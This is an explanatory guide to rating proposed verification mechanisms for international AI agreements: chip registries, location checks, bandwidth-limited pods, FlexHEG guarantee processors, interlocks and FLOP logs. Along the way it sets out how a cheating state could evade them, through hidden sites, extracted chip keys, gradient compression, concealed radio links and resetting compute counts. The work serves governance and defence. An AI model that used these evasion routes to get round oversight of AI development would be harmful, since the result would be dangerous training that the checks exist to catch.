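# How to Assess a Proposed AI Verification Mechanism: Technical Feasibility, Political Feasibility, Effectiveness and Durability

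## What a verification mechanism is and what the four questions ask

A verification mechanism is a tool or process that gives one party evidence about whether another party is keeping an agreed rule. In AI governance, these rules cover how states and companies build and run advanced AI systems. Proposed mechanisms range from satellite photographs of industrial buildings to circuits inside computer chips. A verification regime is the full set of mechanisms, declarations and institutions used to check one agreement. Assessing a proposed mechanism involves four questions: whether the technology exists and works, whether states would accept it, how much it would reveal about a violation, and how long it would stay useful.

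### Why states would want agreements they can check

A government may pursue a kind of AI development that it thinks is too dangerous because a rival might pursue it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI system that would make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction if its developers secured it badly. A state that takes precautions alone weakens its own AI industry and still faces the danger from everyone else's systems. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain if both showed restraint, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

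Reliable verification gives a state less to gain from cheating, because it expects to be caught quickly, and less to fear from holding back, because it expects to catch others who cheat. Harack and colleagues point to the end of the Cold War, when new approaches to verifying missiles widened the range of realistic deals and eventually made the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. Detection has to come early, though, because proof is of little use after a rival has finished its forbidden system. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls for warning signs that are reliable and that appear before the cheating state has gained any meaningful advantage.

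### Chips, compute and the two parties

AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic of AI systems efficiently. Analysts often use one such chip, Nvidia's H100, as a standard unit. A data center is a building that houses AI chips, often thousands of them, along with the power supply and cooling they need. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts. Training means making an AI model by using the chips to process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Inference means using the finished model, for example to answer a question.

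"Compute" means both the specialised chips and the calculation they perform. The unit of calculation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. Wasil and colleagues estimate that training the most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so 10,000 of them, running at 40 per cent of that speed, would need about a month. Several draft agreements set their limits in FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that four name a threshold. Those four would prohibit training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

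Compute attracts this attention because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are files that anyone can copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, explains that frontier systems need large amounts of compute, that big clusters of chips are easy to spot, and that suppliers can withhold chips and anyone with access can count them. It adds that very few firms occupy the critical points in the supply chain, and that TSMC alone manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

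Establishing what a chip is being used for is much harder than establishing where it is. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, according to the *Summary* of verification research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. An inspector can therefore count everything in a data center without learning whether its owner is serving customers or training a prohibited model.

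The literature takes the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the party whose compliance is being checked, either a government or a company on its territory. The verifier does the checking and may be a rival government or a third party. Nuclear arms control has used both kinds of verifier. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects on behalf of many states, while the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly. In an agreement between two AI powers, each would be both prover and verifier, so a government that demands an intrusive mechanism must expect to be subject to it too.

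Verification usually begins with a declaration, in which the prover reports what compute it owns and what it is using it for. Compute use included in the report is declared use, and any use left out is undeclared use. A prover can cheat by lying in the report or by leaving work out of it. The omitted work might be an extra job in a known data center, or it might run in a hidden one. A verifier therefore needs several separate assurances, which Baker and colleagues call verification subgoals. A mechanism that provides one of these may contribute nothing to the others.

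### Three groups of methods

Wasil and colleagues reviewed ten methods and sorted them by whose cooperation each one needs.

National technical means, a term from arms control, are methods a state can use without the consent of the state it suspects. Satellite imagery is the standard example. Analysts look for buildings with unusually heavy cooling equipment, or use infrared images to look for the heat that thousands of chips give off. The IAEA already uses satellite images to evaluate what states report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. A determined prover could respond by building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water. Whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence also count as national technical means.

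Access-dependent methods require the suspected state to let inspectors in. In a data center inspection, visitors compare the identifiers on the chips with the declared inventory, look for signs of tampering and examine the chips' activity logs, if they keep any. Wasil and colleagues cite the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, as the precedent for limited, highly structured visits of this kind. The obvious countermeasures are to hide hardware and falsify the logs.

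Hardware-dependent methods require rules about the chips themselves, so they need the agreement of the countries that make the chips. Location checking is one example. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key that only it holds, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and using several servers can narrow down the region. The method fails if the prover extracts the key and answers from somewhere else. A further problem for all hardware-dependent methods is that many chips already in circulation lack the required features.

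The grouping shows who could block a method. It gives no indication of how well the method would work once nobody blocked it.

### The four questions

Technical feasibility is whether engineers can build, install and secure the mechanism, by when, and at what cost. Security is part of technical feasibility because the prover will often control the building that houses the equipment and may have an intelligence service to attack it with. Political feasibility is whether the states and firms whose consent the mechanism needs would accept it, and under what conditions. Effectiveness is how likely the mechanism is to expose a violation in time, and how often it would wrongly flag a compliant party. Both matter because a mechanism that flagged every data center would catch every violation but couldn't show which parties were complying. Durability is how long the mechanism would stay effective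 and accepted as hardware, AI methods and politics change.

The four questions need separate answers because a mechanism often does well on one and badly on another. On-site inspection needs no new technology, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, rates it as deployable now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates its effectiveness as high but also classes it as invasive. Wasil and colleagues warn that governments may see inspections as a threat to privacy and sovereignty, so a state could refuse them even if they work well. Remote disablement, in which chips slow down or stop unless an authority keeps renewing their licence, still needs technical development. But Ansari describes the principal objection as "political, not technical", because whoever controls the licences has leverage over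 every country that depends on the chips.

Governments can also accept a mechanism that reveals very little. Checks on export paperwork are not intrusive, but Avellar and Grunewald rate their effectiveness as low because smugglers can forge documents. Regulators have used something similar in domestic law. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports above a compute threshold. Ansari observes that both relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of confirming them.

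Even a check that can be built, is accepted and is usually informative can fail against someone who prepares for it. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men with links to the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald recount the allegations, inspectors were shown non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already left for China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm. The inspectors had access, but the serial numbers alone could not have revealed the substitution.

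A verification mechanism can stop working over time even if the mechanism itself doesn't change. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level of compute at which a measure stops working. Their clearest example is satellite imagery. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large water-cooled chillers, which look unusual on a building of that size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling resembles the rooftop equipment of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container. They conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts and may fail below that, though they acknowledge that the figure rests on a single open-source analysis and that deliberate concealment would make detection harder. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given violation every eight months. A violation that takes 10,000 chips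 today would take 1,250 in two years, and satellites with the same capabilities as today's could probably no longer identify the site.

Some mechanisms could become obsolete before they are finished. One proposal would limit the speed at which chips exchange data, so that nobody could join enough of them together for a frontier training run. Ansari notes that chips with such limits do not yet exist, while start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are far smaller than frontier systems, so the proposal still has value, but that value is shrinking. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and a further four years to become widespread enough to matter. The durability of such a mechanism therefore has to be assessed from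 a starting point five and a half to eight years away.

### How other authors divide the problem

Baker and colleagues assessed each of their mechanisms on six properties, chosen because the history of arms control suggests they affect whether states find a regime acceptable. The six properties fall under three of the four questions.

| Criterion in Baker and colleagues | What it measures | Question it falls under |
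|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Probability of quickly detecting a violation by a highly motivated major government | Effectiveness |
| False alarms | How often legitimate activity triggers the mechanism | Effectiveness |
| Confidentiality | What sensitive information the prover would give up | Political feasibility |
| Security | What exploitable points of control the prover would hand to the verifier | Political feasibility |
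| Setup speed | Time for research, development and installation | Technical feasibility |
| Cost | Money or computation that the mechanism consumes | Technical feasibility |

By "security", Baker and colleagues mean the prover's protection against a verifier who might abuse the mechanism, which affects whether the prover would consent. The mechanism's own resistance to tampering is a matter of technical feasibility. Cost also affects political feasibility, since the firms that must install a mechanism are harder to persuade if it is expensive. The table has no row for durability because Baker and colleagues treat it separately, as a broader challenge for any regime. They think it is probably unworkable to prevent violations at a fixed level of compute indefinitely.

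Other authors cover less. Avellar and Grunewald rate maturity, effectiveness and the access a mechanism requires, which correspond roughly to the first three questions. They say little about durability, which is reasonable in a paper about measures the US government could put in place within about a year. Ansari's four-step scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative", mainly measures technical readiness. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, leaving out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, but their breaking point is the most concrete tool for thinking about durability in any of these works. Harack and colleagues rate whole agreements twice, first as things stand and then assuming five years of serious effort. They give rules on the computations inside data centers a "no" as things stand and a "yes" after the five years.

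Ratings of the same mechanism can differ because the raters have different adversaries in mind, so a rating is close to meaningless unless it names the adversary. Avellar and Grunewald rate location checking as highly effective. Ansari calls the software version near-term but says that a version with strong tamper resistance still needs research, and MIRI warns that present chip security would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the chip's key. These judgements are compatible because Avellar and Grunewald are mainly concerned with companies and smugglers who evade export controls, and MIRI with a state that has decided to cheat on a treaty.

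No standard method exists for scoring verification mechanisms. Koopmanschap and Barten say there is "no structured way to evaluate whether these proposals are enforceable", and their own framework addresses only part of the gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper on recording AI cluster traffic, describes AI verification as a research agenda that has only recently emerged. Expert opinion varies widely. For chip-level verification between states, the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars for production at scale to "total impossibility".

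Much of that spread comes from too little testing. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies they describe do not yet exist or have never been stress-tested, and Ansari finds that the mechanisms treaties would need most are also the least mature. Results from cooperative conditions are a poor substitute for stress tests. Software designed to detect AI training from signs such as power draw and network traffic has reached 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative cloud environments, but according to Ansari nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

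## Writing down exactly what the proposal claims

A mechanism's name rarely identifies a design precisely enough to rate it. For example, interconnect bandwidth limits restrict how fast chips exchange data. In the version Ansari surveyed, manufacturers would build the limit into future chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would instead put it in the network equipment around chips already in use, which they expect to take less than two years. A low rating for the first design wouldn't apply to the second.

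Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, describe the task as turning governance goals into "concrete, checkable claims". Amodo's 2026 blog post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives a typical example: "This compute is only being used for inference and not training." An assessor would still need to know which chips the claim covers, over what period, and whether a small training job would make it false. A specification sheet, filled in before any rating begins, makes these details explicit.

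### The lines of the specification sheet

The sheet starts with the rule, including its numbers and definitions. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets its training limits in FLOP. It defines chips as a "networked cluster" if they are in the same place, if the machines holding them exchange data at more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if their owner has networked them to work together. Under that wording, thousands of chips in one building are a single cluster even if the links between them are slow. But the draft includes a note that an annex would have to make the definition of "AI chips" more precise.

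The next two lines are for the claim the mechanism would confirm and the violation it should expose. The claim is usually narrower than the rule. The description of the violation needs to include its size, its location and a deadline for detecting it.

To describe the adversary, many authors use a five-level scale of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, who studied how to protect model weights from theft. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company, describes a range from opportunistic criminals who want money to nation-states with very large resources. OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable cyber institutions. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same five levels to protecting research ideas.

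But the scale was designed for thieves breaking into a building that somebody else guards, and a state that cheats on an agreement may own the building. Scher and Thiergart therefore assume an OC5 state that also has physical access to the chips and may spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. Baker and colleagues go further and consider chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users who all collude with their government. Several security experts they interviewed said this differed from the threats they normally plan for. The adversary line should therefore record both how skilled the prover is and what it controls.

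The access line covers what inspectors may see, touch or install, and how often. Scher and Thiergart point out that more access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, so a proposal that leaves access vague can look cheaper and less intrusive than it would be in practice.

The sheet should next describe the path from physical event to evidence to verdict. With a power meter, the event is the chips drawing electricity, the evidence is the reading, and the verdict is whether declared work can explain it. The step from evidence to verdict is usually the weakest, because an odd reading may have an innocent cause, so the sheet should include the procedure for ambiguous results. Baker and colleagues list options in order of severity, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation to a temporary shutdown of the suspect clusters.

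The proposal should name who builds and who holds every device on that path. According to Baker and colleagues, security is hardest when the prover operates a device from a supplier the verifier doesn't trust. A verifier that owns the device can buy from suppliers it trusts, and can run the same calculation on machines from different makers and compare the results.

The final line lists the assumptions the evidence depends on. Secure boot, for example, lets a chip start only with approved software. But the chip's firmware (its lowest layer of software) reports on itself, so malicious firmware could report that it is genuine. The report is evidence only if someone has checked the firmware another way, such as by scanning the memory that stores it.

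### Placing the mechanism among the four subgoals

Baker and colleagues began with the IAEA's distinction between checking that a declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. They split each of these checks in two to get four subgoals.

| Subgoal | What the verifier confirms | An example of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The prover did the declared work as declared | The prover records a training run as inference |
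| 1.B | The declared work has the properties the rule requires | The prover openly declares a deployment and hopes nobody notices that it lacks approval |
| 2.A | Declared work accounts for all large-scale use of known clusters | The prover runs an extra job and leaves it out of the declaration |
| 2.B | No large undeclared clusters exist | The prover builds a secret site, or hides a cluster inside a known data center |

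If all four subgoals hold, the prover cannot have broken the rule on a large scale, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. A prover could still split a violation between an unreported job and a hidden site, keeping each part below the threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this, such as halving the threshold for each subgoal. None of the four will ever be certain, and a regime is roughly as strong as its weakest subgoal because a prover can choose where to cheat.

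Some rules can be verified with only part of the list. A cap on how much compute a state may own requires only 2.B, because the cap applies whatever the chips are doing. A rule that a company must run the model it claims to run requires only 1.A. For a ban on certain kinds of training, the verifier does not need to check what each inference job was, as long as it can establish how much compute went to purposes other than training.

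Bandwidth limits belong with this last kind of rule. In known data centers, they would support a declaration that certain chips are serving users (part of 1.A) and make a large undeclared training run on those chips impractical (part of 2.A). They would not identify the model or test its properties, so a prover could serve a prohibited model to millions of people without tampering with the network equipment. They also would not help find a secret site. Baker and colleagues say that methods that only sort work into broad types are too coarse to complete any subgoal in full, but they suggest locking chips into fixed groups as one way to check a rule that covers only training.

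### How interconnect bandwidth limits work

Scher and Thiergart propose arranging chips in "pods" of, say, 128. Chips inside a pod would keep their fast links, but the pod's connection to everything outside would be very slow. The idea depends on the difference between what training and inference need to send.

A large training run uses thousands of chips. In the most common arrangement, data parallelism, each pod holds a copy of the model and processes different data. After each step, the pods must share their gradients, which contain one proposed change for each weight. In inference, a pod can hold the whole model, and only the user's text and the reply pass in and out.

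Scher and Thiergart estimate how much data a pod would need to communicate when training or running Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, one set of gradients is about 810 gigabytes. A training step took 6.2 seconds, so each pod would have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second. For inference, they scale up a published figure of 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on 16 chips to get 40,000 tokens a second for a pod. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes of text a second. The gradient traffic is about 1.5 million times as much.

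Scher and Thiergart assume that a cheating state would share gradients 100 times less often than in ordinary training and compress them 100-fold, which reduces the bandwidth it needs to 13.1 megabytes a second. They propose a limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second in each direction, about 1.5 times what inference needs and a hundredth of what this kind of training needs. A run that should take three months would take about 25 years under that limit. But these techniques reduce the ratio of training bandwidth to inference bandwidth from 1.5 million to about 150, so further progress in training over slow links would threaten the limit.

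The prover could also divide the work through pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds different layers of the model and passes on intermediate results that are much smaller than a full set of gradients. Scher and Thiergart estimate that their limit would allow 12.5 tokens a second through such a chain, or 1,250 if the prover found a hundredfold efficiency gain. Llama's training processed about 2.6 million tokens a second.

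These margins are rough. Scher and Thiergart call the limits illustrative and say that extrapolating from 16 chips to 128 is a major source of error because companies publish little about large inference clusters. If a real pod handled twice as many tokens, the limit would slow legitimate customers, although compressing the text could restore the margin.

### The sheet filled in

Most of the entries below come from Scher and Thiergart's discussion of the mechanism. The third column lists what an assessor would still have to find out.

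| Line | Bandwidth limits | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | No training run above an agreed amount of compute | The amount |
| Claim | Pods cannot efficiently join in a large training run | Pods that produce images, audio or video |
| Violation | A run spread over many pods in monitored data centers | Smallest run to detect, and how quickly |
| Adversary | An OC5 state with physical access and billions to spend | Whether its network suppliers collude |
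| Access | Cameras and random inspections, with no access to code, weights or data | How often inspectors visit |
| Path | The operator opens a fast link, a camera or inspector records it, and the verifier finds a breach | Who decides, and what counts as an innocent fault |
| Devices | Switches, cables, cameras and shielding | Who builds and holds each one |
| Conditions | Equipment is genuine, pods have no hidden links, and training needs far more bandwidth than inference | Details of the periods when fast links are allowed |
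| Subgoals | Part of 1.A and 2.A, nothing on 1.B or 2.B | Which other mechanisms cover the rest |

The condition about hidden links is hard to meet. Scher and Thiergart cite an experiment that trained a small model over connections of 500 megabits a second, about the speed of a 5G phone. A concealed radio might therefore be fast enough, and they suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shield that blocks radio signals.

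An assessor should mark a missing entry as missing before trying to fill it, because it is easy to supply whatever would make the mechanism work. The assessor should then try plausible values and see whether the rating changes. The missing amount of compute matters a great deal. A pod of 128 H100s at 40 per cent of full speed performs about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. It would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the strictest threshold in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, in about seven and a half months. It would use only the fast internal links that the proposal allows, so the cameras would show nothing wrong. The same pod would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The mechanism could therefore support a rule set at 10²⁵ FLOP, but would be a poor choice for one set at 10²⁴ unless the pods were much smaller.

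The fast periods need similar treatment. Loading the Llama model into a pod at 1 megabit a second would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would permit a fast connection periodically, perhaps once every 48 hours, and leave the details to future work. A single 400-gigabit link could load the model in about 16 seconds, but it could also send out a full set of gradients in the same time. Nearly 28,000 training steps of 6.2 seconds fit into 48 hours, while the experiments they cite used at most 500 steps between exchanges. An opening every two days therefore looks fairly safe, but an hourly opening, which would come every 580 steps, does not. The assessor could assume one opening every 48 hours, for incoming data only, and label this as the assessor's own assumption.

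Scher and Thiergart are unsure how to handle images and video, which may need more bandwidth than the limit allows, so the claim can cover text-only pods and the assessor can list the rest as unchecked. If the proposal leaves open who makes the switches, the assessor should rate two versions on separate sheets, one for each side's suppliers. Switches from the prover's suppliers might secretly run faster than they appear to, and the prover may suspect switches from the verifier's suppliers of copying its data. If nobody has decided how to tell a faulty cable from a breach, the assessor cannot estimate the false-alarm rate and should leave it blank.

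### Whether keeping the rule reduces the risk

Even a complete sheet covers only whether the prover kept the rule. Baker and colleagues stress that a separate analysis must show whether a technical rule, such as a cap on training compute, serves its purpose. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that they use training compute as a proxy. They would prefer agreements that restrict dangerous development directly, perhaps by requiring an approved safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe), but they think AI safety is not yet understood well enough for that.

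The proxy can fail even if every pod stays within its limit. Scher and Thiergart describe a possible future in which most of the cost of making a model comes from generating high-quality synthetic training text. Generating text is inference, which the slow links allow. If the rule counted only the computation that adjusts the weights, a state could produce a much more dangerous model without breaking the rule. Testing models for dangerous abilities would address the real concern more directly, but MIRI warns that evaluating what frontier systems can do remains difficult.

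Baker and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds where precise ones are impossible, with regular reviews as understanding improves. Someone assessing a mechanism can record the argument that connects the rule to the risk, and who has examined that argument, but should keep this record separate from the mechanism's ratings. Otherwise a good mechanism will get a low rating because the rule it checks was badly chosen, or a mechanism that cannot check its rule will seem more credible because the rule is popular.

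## Does the technology exist, and does it work?

The specification sheet lists every device the mechanism uses to get from a physical event to a verdict. To judge technical feasibility, the assessor rates each device separately, then rates how feasible it is to make them work together. Most proposals combine parts that factories already produce in large numbers with parts that no one has built yet. A single rating for the whole mechanism would average the two, which is misleading because the mechanism needs every part.

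### Rating the parts and then the whole

The assessor first removes any component the mechanism could do without, including those that inspectors or cameras could replace. For each remaining component, the assessor estimates when a version good enough for the adversary on the sheet could be ready. The mechanism can be ready no earlier than the latest of those dates plus the time for integration and installation. Suppose a mechanism needs a seal that is available today, a sensor that needs one more year of work and a processor that needs four. If integration and installation take another year, the mechanism is five years away, and finishing the sensor sooner would not change that.

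Even that date is optimistic when the estimates are uncertain. If five components each have an 80 per cent chance of being ready by a given year, and their delays are independent, the chance that all five are ready is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

Integration needs its own rating because components that work separately can interfere with each other. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives an example. A monitoring device could check an AI chip's work by reading the chip's memory directly, which Nvidia's hardware allows. But Nvidia's Confidential Computing, a security feature that the same mechanism might rely on, blocks outside devices from reading that memory. Nvidia might have to change the feature before a mechanism could use both.

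Engineers often rate a technology's maturity using technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that NASA developed. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principle. At level 4, a component works in a laboratory. Level 6 requires a prototype that works in a relevant environment, and level 9 requires a complete system that has worked in normal use. NASA designed the scale for equipment that faces harsh conditions, not an intelligent opponent, but the relevant environment for a verification mechanism includes a prover that wants the mechanism to fail.

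A laboratory demonstration is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism would work against a state. Experimenters usually test a few devices for a few days with undisguised workloads, while a treaty might depend on hundreds of thousands of devices for years. A state could also buy spare copies and practise attacking them until it succeeded. An assessor should give each component two levels, one for cooperative use and one for use against the adversary on the sheet. The second level should be 6 or above only after skilled attackers with that adversary's access have tried to defeat the component.

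### What Scher and Thiergart estimated

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated dozens of mechanisms on a simpler scale. "High" means they know of no major technological hurdle. "Medium" means the mechanism needs some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. "Low" means the mechanism is either a very difficult technological project or politically intractable, so an assessor has to work out which. They also estimated how long each mechanism would take to design and implement.

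| Mechanism | Rating | Years | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 | Finding the millions of chips already sold |
| Location checks by timed signals | High | 2–4 | Present chips may not protect their secret keys well enough |
| Tamper-evident chips, which show signs of interference | High | 1–5 | Some versions need new chips |
| Tamper-proof chips, which interference would disable | Medium | 1–5 | Some versions need new chips |
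| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) | Medium | 2–5 | Building a trusted processor and enclosure |

A mechanism rated "High" can still take five years, because designing and manufacturing chips is slow even when the engineers know what to do.

For all of these figures, Scher and Thiergart assume worldwide political will comparable to that behind the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They expect that many of the mechanisms would take thousands of people to implement, and they assume those people would be easy to find. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and say they have low confidence in most of the estimates, which they made quickly. An estimate of two years from November 2024 therefore means November 2026 only if somebody began the work in 2024 with that level of support.

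The assessor should also compare old estimates with later evidence. A registry is a database, and new chips come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants, so a registry of new chips could plausibly be ready in under a year. But the alleged Super Micro scheme involved replica servers, so a registry also needs a way to confirm that each chip is the one on the list. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a chip identity able to withstand an adversary would take one to three years. The assessor should use that longer estimate for a registry meant to withstand a cheating state.

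The weakest form of location check already exists. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from communication delays. Such software can help an honest company show where its chips are. If a state is trying to hide its chips, the check still depends on keeping each chip's secret key inside the chip, and Scher and Thiergart thought that new chips with better protection would take at least two more years.

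Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras to provide tamper evidence in data centers would take two to ten person-years of work and give usable results in one to three years. This estimate supports the lower part of Scher and Thiergart's range, at least for versions that don't need new chips.

The evidence on FlexHEG supports the upper part of the range. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype, which takes high-resolution measurements of a chip's power use. It tests one source of data and doesn't control the chip. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed network taps, tamper-proof server enclosures and trusted clusters for analysis among the open research challenges. An assessor in late 2026 would need to see a much more complete prototype before relying on the two-year figure.

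### FlexHEG, component by component

FlexHEG is a good test of the procedure because it is ambitious and its designers have described the parts in detail. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip, or a group of chips, in an enclosure with a second processor. This "guarantee processor" would monitor the AI chip and sign statements about what it does. For example, it could confirm that training a model took fewer than an agreed number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number. The parties could also program it to block work that breaks a rule.

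**The secure enclosure** has to stop the prover from reaching the hardware inside, or at least reveal a breach. Companies already sell tamper-responsive enclosures for small processors that handle cryptographic keys. These enclosures erase the secrets inside when sensors detect a breach. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US certification standard for such devices. Nobody has publicly broken those four, though researchers have broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best available enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

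AI chips are also harder to enclose. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through without giving an attacker a way in. A large enclosure around many chips is easier to design, but one failed chip may force the operator to open it, and an attacker who gets in can reach every chip. A tamper-evident enclosure is simpler because it needs no self-destruct mechanism. Some Cold War seals were reportedly defeated, but secretly defeating the seals on a large fraction of a data center's chips would be much harder.

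**The guarantee processor** must run only approved software, keep its keys secret and be simple enough for rival states to inspect. Open-source designs such as OpenTitan provide a starting point. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be fast enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. They estimate that studying existing processors would take two to four person-years and that designing a new one would take 10 to 40.

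**Control over the chip** is a separate problem, because a processor beside an AI chip may receive only what the chip reports. Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", a component through which all data and instructions must pass to reach the chip. Outsiders could most easily build one by modifying the network card that connects an AI server to the rest of the cluster. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary between customers, which is a precedent for putting security functions there but not for using the cards as interlocks.

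The interlock would encrypt everything that leaves the enclosure, so that only approved chips could read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much computing power this would take. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips, and encryption takes about 75 operations per byte, or 6.75 × 10¹³ operations a second. The chip can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so encrypting this traffic would take computing power equal to about 3 per cent of the chip's. Encrypting the slower connection to the wider network, at 128 gigabytes a second, would take about 0.5 per cent. This removes one possible objection to the interlock, which still has to be built.

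**The checking software** turns the interlock's observations into a statement about a rule. Petrie and Aarne describe how it could count the FLOP behind a model trained on many chips:

1. The operator switches every chip off and on again to clear old results from memory.
2. Each interlock starts a log with its own chip's count at zero.
3. Whenever a chip sends data, its interlock attaches the log.
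4. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own log and, for chips already listed, keeps the higher count.

The log needs a separate entry for each chip to avoid counting work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips kept only a running total, B would add its 1,000 to A's 2,000 and send back a total of 3,000, which A would then add to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With separate entries, the log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

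But the prover could take a half-trained model out of the cluster and bring it back disguised as new data, with the count reset. Petrie and Aarne suggest delaying outside data unless an auditor has already approved it. They calculate that with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP this way would take at least 30 months. The scheme also depends on each interlock having an accurate count of the operations its own chip performed. That number might come from counters inside the AI chip, which the prover's supplier may have made.

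**Updates** let the parties repair flaws and change the rules. Phones and computers already accept only updates that carry the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. FlexHEG would require signatures from several parties, so that no single state could loosen the rules or shut down another's chips. If the guarantee processor only reports on compliance, operators can choose when to update, because each report identifies the version in use. If it enforces rules, an operator could avoid a new rule by refusing the update. Petrie and colleagues would therefore have chips stop working unless they receive regular updates, for example every three months. States might also want a basic set of permissions that nobody could revoke, but the parties could then repair a security flaw in that permanent part only with the user's help.

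The table below collects these judgements. The person-year figures come from Petrie and Aarne. The readiness levels are rough readings of the evidence, meant to show how an assessor might fill in the column.

| Component | Closest thing in use | Level against a state | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Seals and cameras for nuclear materials | 4 | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | Security chips and open-source designs | 3–4 | 12–44 |
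| Interlock and log of the chip's work | Amazon's network cards | 2–3 | About 24 |
| Automated rule checks | None at this scale | 2 | 4 for basic rules, 10 or more for complex ones |
| Multi-party updates | Signed updates on consumer devices | 4–5 | No separate estimate |
| Integration | None | 1–2 | No estimate |

With basic rule checks only, the estimates add up to between 42 and 82 person-years. That is well below the 200 in Scher and Thiergart's definition of "Medium", so the two sources agree on the scale of the research apart from integration, which the sum leaves out and which Petrie and Aarne call their main uncertainty. They expect deployment in two to four years if integration is straightforward. Otherwise, deployment will have to wait until chip designers build the functions into new products.

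FlexHEG's timeline therefore depends on the interlock, the rule checks and the integration, and a better enclosure alone would not shorten it. These estimates also come from people proposing the technology. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they concede early versions may have to compromise on security and the complexity of the rules.

### Confidential computing and the owner as adversary

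Confidential computing is much closer to ordinary use. It lets a customer run code on somebody else's machine while hiding the code and data from the machine's operator. The processor creates a protected area called a trusted execution environment. It uses a secret key to sign an attestation, which is a report on the hardware and the software loaded in that area.

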